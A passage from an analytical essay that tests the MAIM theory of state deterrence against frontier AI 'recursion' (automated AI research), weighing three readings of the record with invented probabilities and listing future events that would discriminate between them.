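Frontier development has accelerated since 2025, no government is known to have attacked a rival's project over it, and the few slowdowns came from companies. This is consistent with MAIM if nobody has reached the red line. That explanation fits the evidence well, since people still direct AI research at Anthropic and current models cannot yet replace an ordinary employee at Epoch AI, let alone a whole research team. If so, rivals had nothing to punish, and the acceleration does not count against MAIM. But the fact that nobody has crossed the line does not support MAIM either, because a threat cannot have deterred an act that no one was yet able to commit.

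Another possibility is that the threat is not yet common knowledge, which would require each government to know the other's red line and to know that the other side understands this. The evidence for this possibility is also good. No government has announced a line, Stokes is still asking Washington to work out when it would intervene, and the September summit produced a conversation but no warnings. If so, governments could still build MAIM, but it would not yet exist in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues claimed, since they wrote that deterrence requires states to understand their position.

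The third reading is that builders would carry on even if their rivals stated the threat clearly. The direct evidence for this is thinner. American developers expect China to spy on them and have responded with better security and plans to stay ahead, which suggests that they treat interference as an obstacle to overcome. But they are reacting to the prospect of theft, and nobody has told them that a recursion would bring an attack. The stronger grounds remain theoretical, such as how little a builder would lose if its attempt failed.

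The first two readings can both be true, and together they explain the record better than the third does. But the record gives little reason to rule any of them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out treating the three as mutually exclusive and equally likely, and that an absence of attacks, threats and government restraint had a 90% chance under each of the first two readings and an 80% chance under the third. After seeing the record, they should put the readings at about 35%, 35% and 31%, barely changed from a third each.

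Other events would be more informative:

| Event | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Governments issue explicit warnings, and builders change their plans | The threat had been unclear, and it works once governments state it |
| A company becomes able to run a recursion, but its government forbids it for fear of foreign attack | The red line deters, and nobody had reached it before |
| A builder starts a recursion after a rival has clearly warned it not to | The threat does not deter |
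| A builder starts a recursion openly before any rival has given a warning | The threat never became common knowledge |
| A rival sabotages a recursion, and the builder tries again | The rival is willing to attack, but attacks only cause delay |

The second event would be easy to misread. A company that stopped just short of a recursion might fear Chinese hackers, but it might also fear losing control of its own system, worry about American regulators or lack the chips. Anthropic's 14-day wait would look much the same from outside whichever of these caused it. To credit MAIM, an observer would need evidence of why the company stopped, such as records of a government's deliberations or testimony from people involved in the decision. Evaluators with access like METR's could collect some of this evidence by asking companies what they would do if they were sure that no foreign state could interfere.
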